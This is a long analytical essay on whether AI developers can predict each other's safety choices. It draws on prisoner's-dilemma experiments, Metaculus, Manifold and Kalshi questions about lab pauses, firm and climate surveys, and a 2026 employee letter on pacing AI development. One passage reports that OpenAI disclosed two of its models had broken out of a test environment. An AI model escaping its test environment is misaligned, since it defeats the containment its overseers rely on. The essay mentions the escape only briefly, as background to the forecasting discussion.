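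The researchers showed recordings of the show to 169 people, mostly social science students in Utrecht and Amsterdam. Each observer saw four to six of the 69 episodes and estimated the probability that each finalist would share, both before and after the finalists' speeches. The observers never learned what the finalists had chosen.

The observers' pay depended on a rule that works like the Brier score and rewards them for reporting what they believe. Someone who believes a player has a 70% chance of sharing expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

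The finalists shared 43% of the time. Observers who were asked to estimate the rate over all 69 episodes also answered 43% on average, though their individual answers had a standard deviation of 21 points. But when the same people judged particular finalists, they put the chance of sharing at 52% on average. Belot and colleagues suggested that seeing a specific person makes observers more trusting than they are in the abstract.

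The observers could barely tell the players who shared from those who grabbed. After the researchers adjusted for each observer's general optimism, forecasts were 7 percentage points higher for sharers than for grabbers. When the researchers counted any forecast above 50% as a prediction of sharing, the observers were right 52% of the time. Someone who predicted "grab" for every finalist would have been right about 57% of the time.

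The averages and standard deviations in the paper imply a Brier score of about 0.33 for the observers' forecasts, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. The forecasts varied widely from player to player, but little of the variation matched what the players did. Observers with extreme forecasts also tended to move towards the middle after the speeches. Belot and colleagues think this is most likely because people report their beliefs with a lot of random error. Each observer would have done better by moving every forecast most of the way towards the group's rate.

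### Cues that helped

The most informative cue was an unprompted promise to share. Of the 45 finalists who made one, 73% shared, compared with 28% of the 74 who made no explicit promise. The observers noticed this cue but raised their forecasts by only about 5 percentage points, when the true difference was 45.

The other 19 promises came in answer to a question from the presenter. One table in the paper swaps the 45 and the 19, but the text makes clear which is which. Nearly every finalist who was asked said they would share, but only 26% of those who promised did. The observers raised their forecasts by 10 points for those who were telling the truth and lowered them by 4 points for those who were lying. The researchers suggested that a surprise question makes a lie harder to disguise. Since only about five of these players told the truth, this is weak evidence that observers can spot liars.

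On this evidence, a commitment that an executive volunteers may deserve more weight than an agreeable answer to an interviewer, such as Hassabis's "I think so". But contestants in a one-off game are not much like companies with reputations to keep.

The observers used other cues with mixed success. Women were 19 percentage points more likely to share than men, but the observers expected a difference of 8 points. Players who had contributed little to the prize shared more often, and the observers missed this pattern. They rightly ignored age and attractiveness.

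The two finalists' choices in an episode were unrelated. In 19% of episodes both finalists shared, almost exactly the rate that independent choices would produce. The observers also wrongly expected the two to make similar choices. An observer of AI developers could make the same mistake and see a common cause where companies are deciding separately.

### Predictions after a conversation

Executives at frontier developers often know one another, so experiments in which players predict the choices of people they have met are closer to their situation. In *Behavior, communication, and assumptions about other people's behavior in a commons dilemma* (Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee, 1977), participants talked before making their choices and then predicted what the others would do. Belot and colleagues report that the predictions were 3 points better than chance in the first experiment and worse than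 chance in the second.

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan got better results in 1993. They put 99 students in groups of three strangers, told them a prisoner's dilemma would follow and let them talk for 30 minutes. Each student then predicted what the other two would do. These predictions were 11 points better than chance. Frank and colleagues thought the small groups helped, because an earlier study with much larger groups had found lower accuracy.

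Belot and colleagues objected to how these studies measured chance. If 75% of players cooperate, a forecaster who randomly predicts cooperation 75% of the time will be right 62.5% of the time, and the studies treated that figure as chance. But someone who always predicts cooperation will be right 75% of the time without knowing anything about the individual players. Belot and colleagues found that the predictions in these studies were no better than this tougher benchmark.

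Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, used a measure that avoids the problem. They divided the odds that a player predicts cooperation from a partner who will cooperate by the odds that the player predicts it from a partner who will defect. This ratio is 1 if players can't tell cooperators from defectors, and a player who makes the same prediction about everyone gets no credit. They combined three earlier experiments with three of their own, about 1,370 predictions in all, and found a ratio of 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57).

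The results of the six experiments varied more than chance would explain. Sparks and colleagues' own three gave ratios of 0.90, 2.19 and 4.00. The one that found no predictive ability had the largest groups, which fits Frank and colleagues' explanation. Players in the third experiment knew that the others would learn what they had chosen, but leaving that experiment out lowers the combined ratio only to 1.99. The researchers excluded players who announced that they would defect, because their partners always believed them. Including them would have made the predictions look more accurate.

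A ratio of 2.19 is compatible with Belot and colleagues' objection. Suppose a player predicts cooperation from 60% of the partners who will defect. With that ratio, the player predicts it from 77% of the partners who will cooperate. If 70% of partners cooperate, the player is right 66% of the time, while someone who always predicts cooperation is right 70% of the time. The player knows something about individuals, but not enough to be more accurate than someone who relies only on the group's rate.

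Knowing a partner beforehand may help players predict that partner's choice, though the evidence is thin. In one of the earlier experiments, players who already knew each other predicted every choice correctly, but they were a small minority of the sample. In Sparks and colleagues' first experiment, acquaintances were right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance.

### Expecting others to choose as oneself

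In the game show study, an observer's own choice was the best predictor of their forecasts. Belot and colleagues asked the observers to play the same prisoner's dilemma, hypothetically in Utrecht and with a chance of real money in Amsterdam. Those who shared had estimated the overall rate of sharing about 11 points higher than those who grabbed, and had rated individual finalists about 5 points more likely to share. They were no better at predicting which finalists would share.

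Psychologists call this tendency the false consensus effect. Observers gave their forecasts before they knew they would play, so they weren't inventing forecasts to excuse a selfish choice. But people's beliefs about others could still influence their own choices, as they do for a conditional cooperator. People's own preferences could also influence their beliefs, if they assume that others share those preferences, as the constant defectors in Aoyagi and colleagues' repeated games may have done.

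Some projection is reasonable, because a person's own choice is evidence about people like them. A developer that starts out thinking every rate of safety investment in its industry is equally likely should estimate the rate at two-thirds if it invests itself and one-third if it doesn't. But it should give its own choice no more weight than any other company's. After it has seen what nine other companies did, its own choice should change the estimate by only about 8 percentage points.

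Projection can make a group look good at predicting its own rate even when its members know nothing about each other. Suppose each of the ten developers in the Brier score example assumes the other nine will do whatever it does. The six investors give every rival a 100% chance of investing, and the other four give every rival 0%. The average of these 90 forecasts is 60%, the true rate. Yet 48 of the 90 forecasts are wrong, and the Brier score is 0.53, more than twice as bad as forecasting 60% every time.

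An industry's average expectation can therefore match what companies do simply because each company expects its rivals to act as it does. Researchers can check for this projection by testing whether companies that invest in safety expect more safety investment from rivals than companies that don't. Projection also matters for cooperation, because it makes careful developers trust too many rivals and careless ones too few.

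The game show study may contain a trace of this. About 52% of the observers chose to share when they played, and their average forecast for individual finalists was also 52%, though the match may be a coincidence.

Projection can also make people seem better at predicting individuals than they are. Suppose that after a long talk, some groups of students get on well and all cooperate, while the other groups don't get on and all defect. A student who assumes the others will make the same choice as her will be right every time, without having read anybody's character. This could account for some of the accuracy Frank and colleagues found. It can't explain the 7 points in the game show study, because the observers were judging strangers on a recording.

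### Forecasts in AI race games

No published study appears to have asked people or language models to forecast both the overall rate of safe choices in an AI race and each participant's choice. *Humans Are More Diverse* comes closest, but its language models played the race themselves instead of forecasting human players' choices.

Its results do show that similar average rates can come from different patterns of play. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but 52% of its sequences of moves fitted none of the eleven common patterns in the data, compared with 13% across all the people and models. Human players' individual rates of Unsafe play covered nearly the whole possible range at each level of risk, so the average of 56% describes few of them well. The researchers also trained a program to identify the player, either a person or one of the seven models, from five rounds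 of play. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, but it identified only 33% of the human sequences as human because people's play overlapped with that of several models.

In the classifier that predicted people's next moves, the opponent's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight and the player's own previous move for only 6%. So the choice a rival has just seen someone else make may predict its next move better than its own latest choice does.

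Researchers have found similar problems when using language models to simulate people in other games. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), the selected model reproduced how cooperation fell and then levelled off in a large prisoner's dilemma experiment. But the simulated players varied less than the human ones and responded differently to their neighbours' cooperation. Adding some players who chose at random made the simulation more realistic in some respects but did not correct those responses.

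In other tests, models often got the rate wrong too. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that no model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell within the human range of 20% to 50%. In the public goods game, only one of the eleven models with complete results reproduced the decline in contributions that people show. A simple simulated player based on Fischbacher and colleagues' conditional cooperators also reproduced it, with contributions falling from 48% to 7% of what players had.

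These studies tested whether models behave like people, but a model that doesn't could still forecast them well. Yellin, Ezra and colleagues (2026) address forecasting more directly in *Decoding the Human Factor*, where they train a model specifically to predict individuals' strategic choices. They report that it does so with high fidelity, but they are assessing their own model, and they don't include AI races among the uses described in the abstract.

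The public data from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could allow a direct test. A person or a language model could read the first four rounds of a race, then estimate each player's probability of choosing Unsafe in the fifth and the overall rate of Unsafe choices. If 56% of the fifth-round choices were Unsafe, a forecaster who gave every player 56% would score about 0.25, so only a lower score would show an ability to tell the players apart. Language models may have seen the data in training, so new races would be a fairer test for them.

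## Public forecasts about named AI developers

Three websites host probability forecasts of what particular AI developers will do, and the deadlines for some of these forecasts have passed. Metaculus combines its users' estimates into one community forecast. Traders bet play money on Manifold and real money on Kalshi, an American exchange. On both, the price of a contract that pays out if an event happens is roughly the traders' probability for that event.

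### A pause before 2026

The closest question to this subject is Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024). Users estimated the chance that one of these companies would stop its largest training runs on safety grounds by the end of 2025. According to the rules of Manifold's copy of the question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, an announcement by any one of the three would have made the answer Yes, however short the pause.

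The table compares the community forecast with a simple benchmark, the forecast of someone who started at 5% and thought a pause was equally likely in each remaining month.

| Date | Community forecast | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 5% | 5% |
| January 2025 | 4% | 4% |
| June 2025 | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| September 2025 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| October 2025 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Until June, the forecast fell about as much as the passing of time alone would explain. By the autumn it was well below that benchmark, so forecasters had become more confident that nobody would pause. The number of forecasters also rose from 85 in June to 129 in October, and the newcomers may have been more sceptical.

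In January 2025, forecasters disagreed more than Metaculus's median of 4% suggests. The mean was 6.7%, so some users thought a pause was much more likely than most did. Manifold's copy of the question was at 12% at about the same time. Someone who believed the 4% estimate could have bet against a pause on Manifold and earned about 14% by the start of 2026, but few people may have wanted to tie up play money for a year.

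The answer was almost certainly No. Kalshi's market on AI pauses defined a pause much more broadly and covered the same three companies and xAI. It opened in December 2024 and would have closed early if any of the four had paused, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*. It was still trading in June 2026.

With a No outcome, the five forecasts in the table have an average Brier score of about 0.001, where 0 is perfect. A forecast of 0% for every possible pause would have scored even better, so the result is less impressive than it looks. A single No also can't show whether 5% or 1% was the better forecast in 2024, because No was very likely either way. It would take about 56 independent questions of this kind, all ending in No, to favour the 1% forecaster by ten to one. One Yes would favour the 5% forecaster by five to one, cancelling out 39 of those Nos.

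The outcomes of real questions about pauses are correlated. In a year when no new model alarms its developer, they will probably all be No, so a forecaster learns little more from getting ten right than from getting one right.

### Forecasts for each company

Because a single pause by any of the three companies would have settled that question, it can't show whether forecasters could tell the companies apart. jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, had Metaculus users forecast each company separately. It was one of several such questions opened in September 2023 with a deadline at the end of 2024, and four of them have these answers:

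| Had the company done this by the deadline? | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused a model because of dangerous capabilities | No | No | No |
| Practised its emergency response plans | No | No | No |
| Created a board risk committee | Yes | No | No |
| Had a merge-and-assist clause | Yes | No | No |

Ten of the 12 answers are No, so a forecaster who expected little from any company would usually have been right. The forecasts on the other two questions show whether forecasters knew more than that.

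Days before the deadline, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* gave each of the three companies a 0.5% chance of creating one. The question resolved Yes for OpenAI, so the three forecasts had a Brier score of 0.33, worse than forecasting 50% for each company. The committee was probably the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which *All the labs AI safety plans* lists among the bodies that receive reports on the company's models. Unless OpenAI created it in the last days of December, forecasters had either overlooked it or thought it didn't fit the question's wording.

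The forecasters did much better on emergency plans. In December 2024 the forecast in Metaculus' *Will the listed AI companies/labs practice implementing emergency response plans* was 0.1% for each company, and all three answers were No. But a company can rehearse an emergency in private, so the forecasters may have correctly predicted only that outsiders would see no evidence of a rehearsal.

Together, the six forecasts on committees and emergency plans have a Brier score of 0.165. Giving every company a 10% chance on both questions would have scored 0.143. The community was right on five of the six forecasts but did worse than that because it was almost certain about the one it got wrong.

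Forecasters did tell the companies apart on the merge-and-assist clause, OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. In Metaculus' *Will the listed AI companies/labs have merge and assist clauses* (2023), the community's baseline score was 86.3, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. A steady forecast of about 91% for the right answer would get the same score. However, OpenAI had made this promise before the question opened, so the score shows that forecasters knew what was in the company's documents, not that they could predict its conduct.

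The most detailed forecasts for individual companies come from Metaculus's *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior* (2024), which covered 17 companies up to the end of 2025. The question's short name refers to METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, so the companies' own tests presumably didn't count. An early set of forecasts gave Google DeepMind a 50% chance of having its models evaluated, Microsoft 25%, Meta 14%, xAI 11% and Amazon 10%. The other 12 ranged from 7% for Apple to 1% for Baidu. By October 2025 Google DeepMind had fallen to 20%, Microsoft to 4% and xAI to 3%.

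The early forecasts add up to 1.6 companies out of 17, an average of 9.6% each. Whether it paid to separate the companies depends on which ones had their models evaluated:

| Companies evaluated | Brier score of the separate forecasts | Brier score of 9.6% for every company |
|---|---|---|
| Only Google DeepMind | 0.022 | 0.057 |
| None | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| Only DeepSeek (forecast 4.5%) | 0.076 | 0.057 |

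The separate forecasts can do better only if Google DeepMind or Microsoft is among the companies evaluated. Even then, the ranking might reflect how well known each company is and how close it is to the frontier, because the top-ranked companies are also the large American ones. A forecaster could produce much the same list without knowing anything about the companies' attitudes to safety.

### Joint promises and help for rivals

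Metaculus users forecasting *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) estimated the chance that at least three leading companies would jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities before 2026. The question initially covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. In June 2025 the forecast was 10%, four times the forecast for a pause by any one of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That makes sense if forecasters thought companies were more willing to sign a joint commitment than to stop training.

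If the four companies decided independently, each would need about a 32% chance of signing for three signatures to be 10% likely. That seems too high for companies that were so unlikely to pause. More plausibly, forecasters expected them to sign together or not at all, for instance after an incident that alarmed all of them.

By November 2025 the forecast had fallen to 0.5%, and the answer was No. A small Manifold market on the same question was at 14% in late October and 2% in December. For anyone judging rivals by these numbers that autumn, the choice of website would have mattered more than the latest news.

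An even more direct question about cooperation was whether OpenAI would act on its promise to help a rival. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI have triggered its 'Assist Clause'* put the chance of this happening before 2026 at 12% in October 2024. Their forecast fell to 3.3% by February 2025 and 1% by October, and the question resolved No. As with the pause, forecasters were right to think it unlikely, but their scores can't show how unlikely it was.

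Forecasters have also correctly expected companies to do less for safety. In January 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team* was 50% for 2026. It rose to 65% by October, and the answer was Yes. The Brier score improved from 0.25 to 0.12, which is respectable for an uncertain event. But the question covered any leading developer, so the forecast doesn't show whether users knew which company it would be.

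The same is true of a question about a count. In *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies*, RyanBeck (2023) asked users to predict how many of these developers would say before 2025 that they intended to follow the G7's code of conduct for AI. The answer was one, so a user could have predicted the number correctly but expected it to be the wrong company.

Forecasters seem to remain pessimistic on questions with later deadlines. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *AI labs collaborate at least a little on safety in 2030?* gave an 11% chance that every frontier developer would be working with at least one other on safety. The forecast that some company would release a frontier model in 2029 without an outside test for dangerous capabilities was 75%, up from 51% a year earlier. In July 2026, users on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits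 before 2027?* gave a 10% chance that the head of one of those companies would publicly commit to specific limits on AI autonomy before 2027, down from 22% the previous October.

### How much the wording matters

A forecast of "a pause" can mean very different things, as the rules of three questions show:

| Where | What counts | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | One of three companies announces a pause of all training runs above a certain size | End of 2025 | 2.5% (June 2025) |
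| Kalshi | One of four companies pauses training or development of any model, or any other AI research | End of 2026 | 10% (June 2026) |
| Manifold | A very large technology company announces a concrete pause, cut or delayed release | End of 2026 | 25% (May 2026) |

The forecasts are higher when the definitions are broader. The deadlines and forecasters also differ, so wording is only part of the explanation, but the Kalshi market suggests it could be a large part. Under the terms of Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, a developer that halts one minor project for safety reasons has paused. One trader complained in January 2026 that companies routinely pause development and delay models over safety concerns. If so, the true answer would be Yes almost every year. The price was still low, probably because the market's source is the *New York Times*. Traders therefore had to predict both whether a company would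 pause and whether the newspaper would report it, and routine delays seldom make the news.

Few people trade on these questions, so a few trades can move their prices. Kalshi's market had a total volume of about $27,000 after 14 months, and the Manifold question in the table had three traders.

Some traders may have inside information. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes a market on a 2023 public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, in which people who had seen the statement before publication placed bets. Commenters disagreed about whether that counts as prediction. Kalshi bars the companies' employees, and anyone else with inside information, from trading on its pause market. This is fairer to other traders, but it excludes the people who know most about whether a pause is coming, so the market is less useful to a rival developer than one that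 included insiders.

Public forecasts cover safety behaviour that outsiders can see, such as committees, clauses and announcements, and largely omit the safety work itself. None of these questions is about how much a developer spends on safety, which outsiders can hardly see. No expert panel appears to have published forecasts of safety spending or pauses by named developers.

### The forecasts and the pauses of 2026

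In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Anthropic also said that year that it had postponed a training run. These events don't prove the 2025 forecasts wrong, since the deadline was the end of 2025 and the models that caused concern came later. A pause like OpenAI's appears to meet Kalshi's condition, but it is unclear whether it would have met Metaculus's, which required a company to stop all its runs above a certain size.

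OpenAI's pause should be compared with the forecasts for 2026, above all Kalshi's. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* recorded a price of 10% on 3 June, eleven weeks before the announcement. If the market settles as Yes, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. A single case can't show that the price was wrong, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. But it is some evidence against the price, because a pause was five times as likely if the true chance was 50% as if it was 10%.

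The price was also defensible given what people knew in June. OpenAI's safety framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a forecaster saw a 20% chance that some developer would reach such a level before the end of the year, and a 60% chance that it would then disclose this and pause as promised. The chance of a pause happening this way would be 12%. A forecaster who read the framework carefully could therefore have reached roughly the market price, and would have known which news to watch for.

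In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he had discussed the "need" for a slowdown, according to Axios. Forecasters should then have raised their estimate of the chance of a pause, though Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that many of the employees who had signed the petition on pacing AI development did not want one. OpenAI then paused for two weeks, which is short enough that a leading company would lose little. Forecasters who took a pause to mean a long, industry-wide stop would have underestimated the chance of a brief one by a single company.

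### Forecasting a response to a rival

A conditional cooperator thinking of pausing first needs to know how likely its rivals are to follow if it does. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of whether anyone will pause would not give it that probability. Metaculus's 2.5% was the chance that any developer would pause when nobody had started. There could be a 2.5% chance that any company pauses and still a 70% chance that the others would join one that did. With the two-thirds threshold from the earlier example, a developer would be justified in acting safely if it used the 70% figure, but not if it used the 2.5%.

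Metaculus' conditional pairs could supply the second figure. Users make one forecast assuming an event happens and another assuming it doesn't, and Metaculus annuls the forecast whose condition isn't met. In *LLM passes ARA before 2025?*, for example, the event was a language model passing a test of its ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. The forecast that a developer would pause training over a dangerous capability was 3% if a model passed and 1% if none did. No model passed, so only the 1% forecast counted.

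Paired conditional forecasts don't necessarily measure cause and effect. Fifteen users expected AGI in 2030 if three developers issued a joint statement and in 2028 if they didn't. The users may have thought the promise would slow development, or that companies would only make it if AGI was further away anyway. A forecast that Google DeepMind would pause if OpenAI did would be ambiguous too, because an alarming discovery could make both stop even if neither cared what the other was doing. Metaculus would also annul that forecast if OpenAI didn't pause, so forecasters would rarely learn how accurate they were.

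## Surveys and field experiments on what firms and people believe about others

The people forecasting pauses on Metaculus and Kalshi were mostly onlookers. A developer's own estimate of what its rivals will do matters more, because the developer acts on it, but no published study appears to have measured such estimates. Economists have measured similar beliefs among ordinary firms and the public. They ask people what share of others do something, compare the answers with the true share, and then tell some respondents the true share to see whether their plans change.

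### What European firms believe about their competitors

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, ran an experiment inside a regular survey of firms by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. In late 2025, interviewers asked a senior executive at each firm to guess what percentage of other firms of similar size in the same sector had invested in AI by June 2025. Executives gave one guess for their own country and another for Germany, France and Italy. In twelve EU countries, 3,316 firms answered all the key questions, and about 1,750 others skipped at least one.

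The researchers then gave a random half of the firms the actual percentages for similar firms, taken from an earlier round of the survey. Every firm predicted how many competitors would invest in AI over the next 12 months, then said what percentage of its own investment it expected to put into AI over the same period.

On average, executives guessed that about 16% of firms in their own country were investing, some 14 percentage points below the survey figure. Their guesses for Germany, France and Italy were 7 points too low. The guesses also barely reflected the real differences between countries. The share of firms investing ranged from 20% in Greece to 48% in Austria, but the average guess in each country stayed between about 12% and 22%, so Austrian executives underestimated the share by far more than Greek ones.

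The "actual" percentages are estimates that the researchers calculated for 96 groups of firms. The average group had 56 firms and the smallest had three. Small groups produce errors in both directions, so these errors can't easily explain why most firms guessed too low. But if firms that had invested in AI were more willing to answer questions about it, the true gap would be smaller than it looks.

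Accurate information raised both expectations and plans:

| Average answer | Firms given no figures | Firms given the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of similar firms at home expected to invest in AI | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Share of similar firms in Germany, France and Italy expected to invest | 28.2% | 31.5% |
| Share of own investment planned for AI | 8.3% | 10.1% |

Executives revised their guesses partway towards the figures, whether they had first guessed too low or too high. Baumann and colleagues estimated that executives gave the new information a weight of about one-third and their original guess about two-thirds.

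Each informed firm received the domestic and foreign figures together. Some firms had been badly wrong about their own country and others about the three large countries, so the researchers could separate the two effects. They compared informed and uninformed firms that had started with similar errors, and checked which correction went with a change in plans. For each extra percentage point of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest, it planned to raise AI's share of its own investment by 0.57 percentage points. Expectations about foreign competitors had no statistically significant effect.

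Firms might follow domestic competitors because they fear falling behind, or because a similar firm's decision to buy AI suggests that AI is profitable. The effect looked larger for small firms and in less concentrated markets, where competition is probably fiercer. This is consistent with a fear of falling behind, but Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that several of these comparisons are statistically weak.

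The main result also concerns plans rather than money spent, and executives stated those plans minutes after hearing the figures, without having to spend anything. Firms that had overestimated their competitors tended to lower their plans, so a general wish to sound enthusiastic about AI is unlikely to explain the result. But a wish to sound in step with competitors would produce the same pattern.

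### From buying AI to making it safe

These firms use AI and spend money on it. More than half have fewer than 15 employees, and none of the questions concerned safety. The experiment is good evidence that firms can be badly wrong about their competitors and that correcting them changes their stated plans, but it is not evidence about how frontier developers see each other.

Generalizing from AI spending to safety spending is a large step because the motives may push in different directions. A firm that learns more of its competitors are buying AI has two reasons to buy more itself: it fears falling behind, and their purchases suggest that AI is profitable. A developer that learns its rivals are spending more on safety might decide that the danger is real, or that it can be careful too without falling behind, but it might also see a chance to get ahead by spending less. Only an experiment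 on safety spending could show which response is most common.

The experiment also measured beliefs about a rate among anonymous firms. A frontier developer has a handful of close rivals and knows them by name, so it may know more about what they are doing than a Greek builder knows about other builders. But competitors might notice a firm's AI investment or hear about it from a supplier, while much safety work is invisible from outside.

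### What people believe about others' climate action

Climate action resembles safety more closely than buying AI does, because each person bears the burden of their own action while everyone shares the benefit. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 8,000 American adults. Each chose how to divide $450 between themselves and a charity that fights global warming, and the researchers carried out the choices of some randomly selected participants. Participants also estimated what share of Americans try to fight global warming and what share think people should, with a reward for accuracy.

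In the first wave of the survey, 62% of respondents said they were trying to fight global warming and 79% thought that people should. Two-thirds of respondents underestimated the first figure and three-quarters underestimated the second. The average guess for the second figure was 61%.

People who believed that more Americans were trying to fight global warming donated more. A one-standard-deviation increase in this belief was associated with $12 more in donations, similar to the difference for patience ($15) and well below that for altruism ($52). As in the laboratory, this correlation alone doesn't show that the belief caused people to donate more.

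The second wave therefore included an experiment. Participants who learned that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming gave $12 (4.7%) more than those who learned nothing, and those who learned that 79% think people should do so gave $16 (6.3%) more. The effects were largest among people who doubted that humans cause climate change or that it is a threat. If AI executives responded the same way, learning what rivals were doing might sway those who are not persuaded by arguments about danger. But donors don't risk falling behind a competitor when they give, as AI developers might when they invest in safety.

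The four researchers repeated the comparison of actual and perceived willingness on a much larger scale in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), interviewing almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. Across these countries, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that 43% of others in their country would. According to Our World in Data, people guessed too low in every country.

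### How far to trust the climate results

People can say yes to an interviewer without giving anything, so the 69% may overstate how many would really give. If so, the guess of 43% could be closer to the truth, and respondents would be realistic about their neighbours rather than pessimistic. Support also falls when questions ask people to do something themselves. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a study in 63 countries, found that support for climate policies averaged 72%, while willingness to share climate information on social media averaged 57%.

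The American study partly addresses this objection, because its participants could lose real money and also underestimated how much others donated. But the $450 was a windfall that most of them never received, and giving away a windfall is easier than giving up income.

The American experiment also measured an immediate response. Participants donated in the same survey that gave them the true figures, and half finished it within 18 minutes. A company has to maintain its safety budget for years as its rivals' behavior changes, and the experiment can't show whether a corrected belief would last that long.

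It is also unclear how much of the response was conditional cooperation. Someone who gives because others give should give less after learning that fewer people take part than they had thought. Participants who had overestimated the true share gave slightly more after learning it, though the change was not statistically significant. The information may have worked partly as a reminder that climate change matters. Evidence on how people respond to the conduct of other countries is mixed too. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) noted in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* that some recent research had found that public approval of climate action does not depend on what other countries do.

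### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The largest body of evidence from inside AI companies is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by employees. It appeared on 28 July 2026 with support from the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

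A copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 are anonymous:

| Employer | Signatories | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

The letter had 1,324 signatories by early August, according to Willison. The early signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios.

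The letter's premise is that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. Press reports made a stronger claim, that no company can risk slowing alone or that none will. Someone could sign the letter and still think that a particular rival would resist the pressure, or that their own company should.

Some signatories went further in comments beside their names. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, and Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Both comments are pessimistic forecasts about rivals. Other signatories were more hopeful about some rivals than others. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, thought American companies could coordinate and considered an arms race with China the larger threat. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that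 China had indicated a desire to collaborate on safety.

Only 70 people left comments, about 6% of those on the list, and few wrote about what other companies would do. The comments are useful as examples of what insiders think, but they can't show how common each view is.

### What a signature shows about beliefs

An employee who signs the letter accepts its wording and, if named, is willing to let employers and rivals see the signature. Signing doesn't show how likely the employee thinks any particular rival is to slow down, and it doesn't commit the employee's company to anything. Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher, thinks an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather see one planned than improvised in a crisis.

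The letter is also a poor test of which game the developers are in, because conditional cooperators and would-be defectors both have reason to sign it. Even a company that would cheat on a voluntary slowdown could want a government to enforce one on every company, including itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of companies willing to match a rival's restraint would endorse such a letter, as would 70% of those planning to exploit it. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that a rival was willing should raise that to only 56% after seeing its endorsement, which is still below the two-thirds threshold in the earlier example.

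The list also doesn't show what share of each company's staff signed. Google employs far more people than Anthropic, many of them in work unrelated to frontier AI, so the counts don't measure how opinion is divided within each company. At most 18 of the original signatories worked for any developer outside the four largest groups, so the list gives almost no information about xAI or the Chinese companies. People who worry that the least cautious developer will undermine a slowdown therefore learn little about the companies most likely to be that developer.

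Employees may also disagree with the people who make the decisions. The Next Web reported that on the day Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". A forecaster who predicted Meta's conduct from Zhao's signature would have ignored Zuckerberg, who has more power. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, complained that the companies' leaders "could just stop" without asking Washington. This is a fair point about their power, but it assumes that a company would achieve something by stopping alone, which a conditional cooperator doubts.

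The letter may have had more effect on second-order beliefs. Before it appeared, a Google researcher who wanted a slowdown could suspect that colleagues at OpenAI wanted one too, but she couldn't be sure, and she didn't know whether they knew what she wanted. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Jeff Klingner of Google expected coordination to become possible once people in all the companies, in both China and the United States, saw that the others also wanted to slow down. The climate studies suggest this is plausible for individuals, but companies' intentions remained uncertain because the letter made only their employees' wishes common knowledge.

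### Surveys of AI researchers

No published survey appears to have asked staff at frontier developers what they expect other developers to do. Existing surveys mostly ask what respondents believe about AI or what companies ought to do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those emailed. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. None of the nine statements they rated was about how companies would behave.

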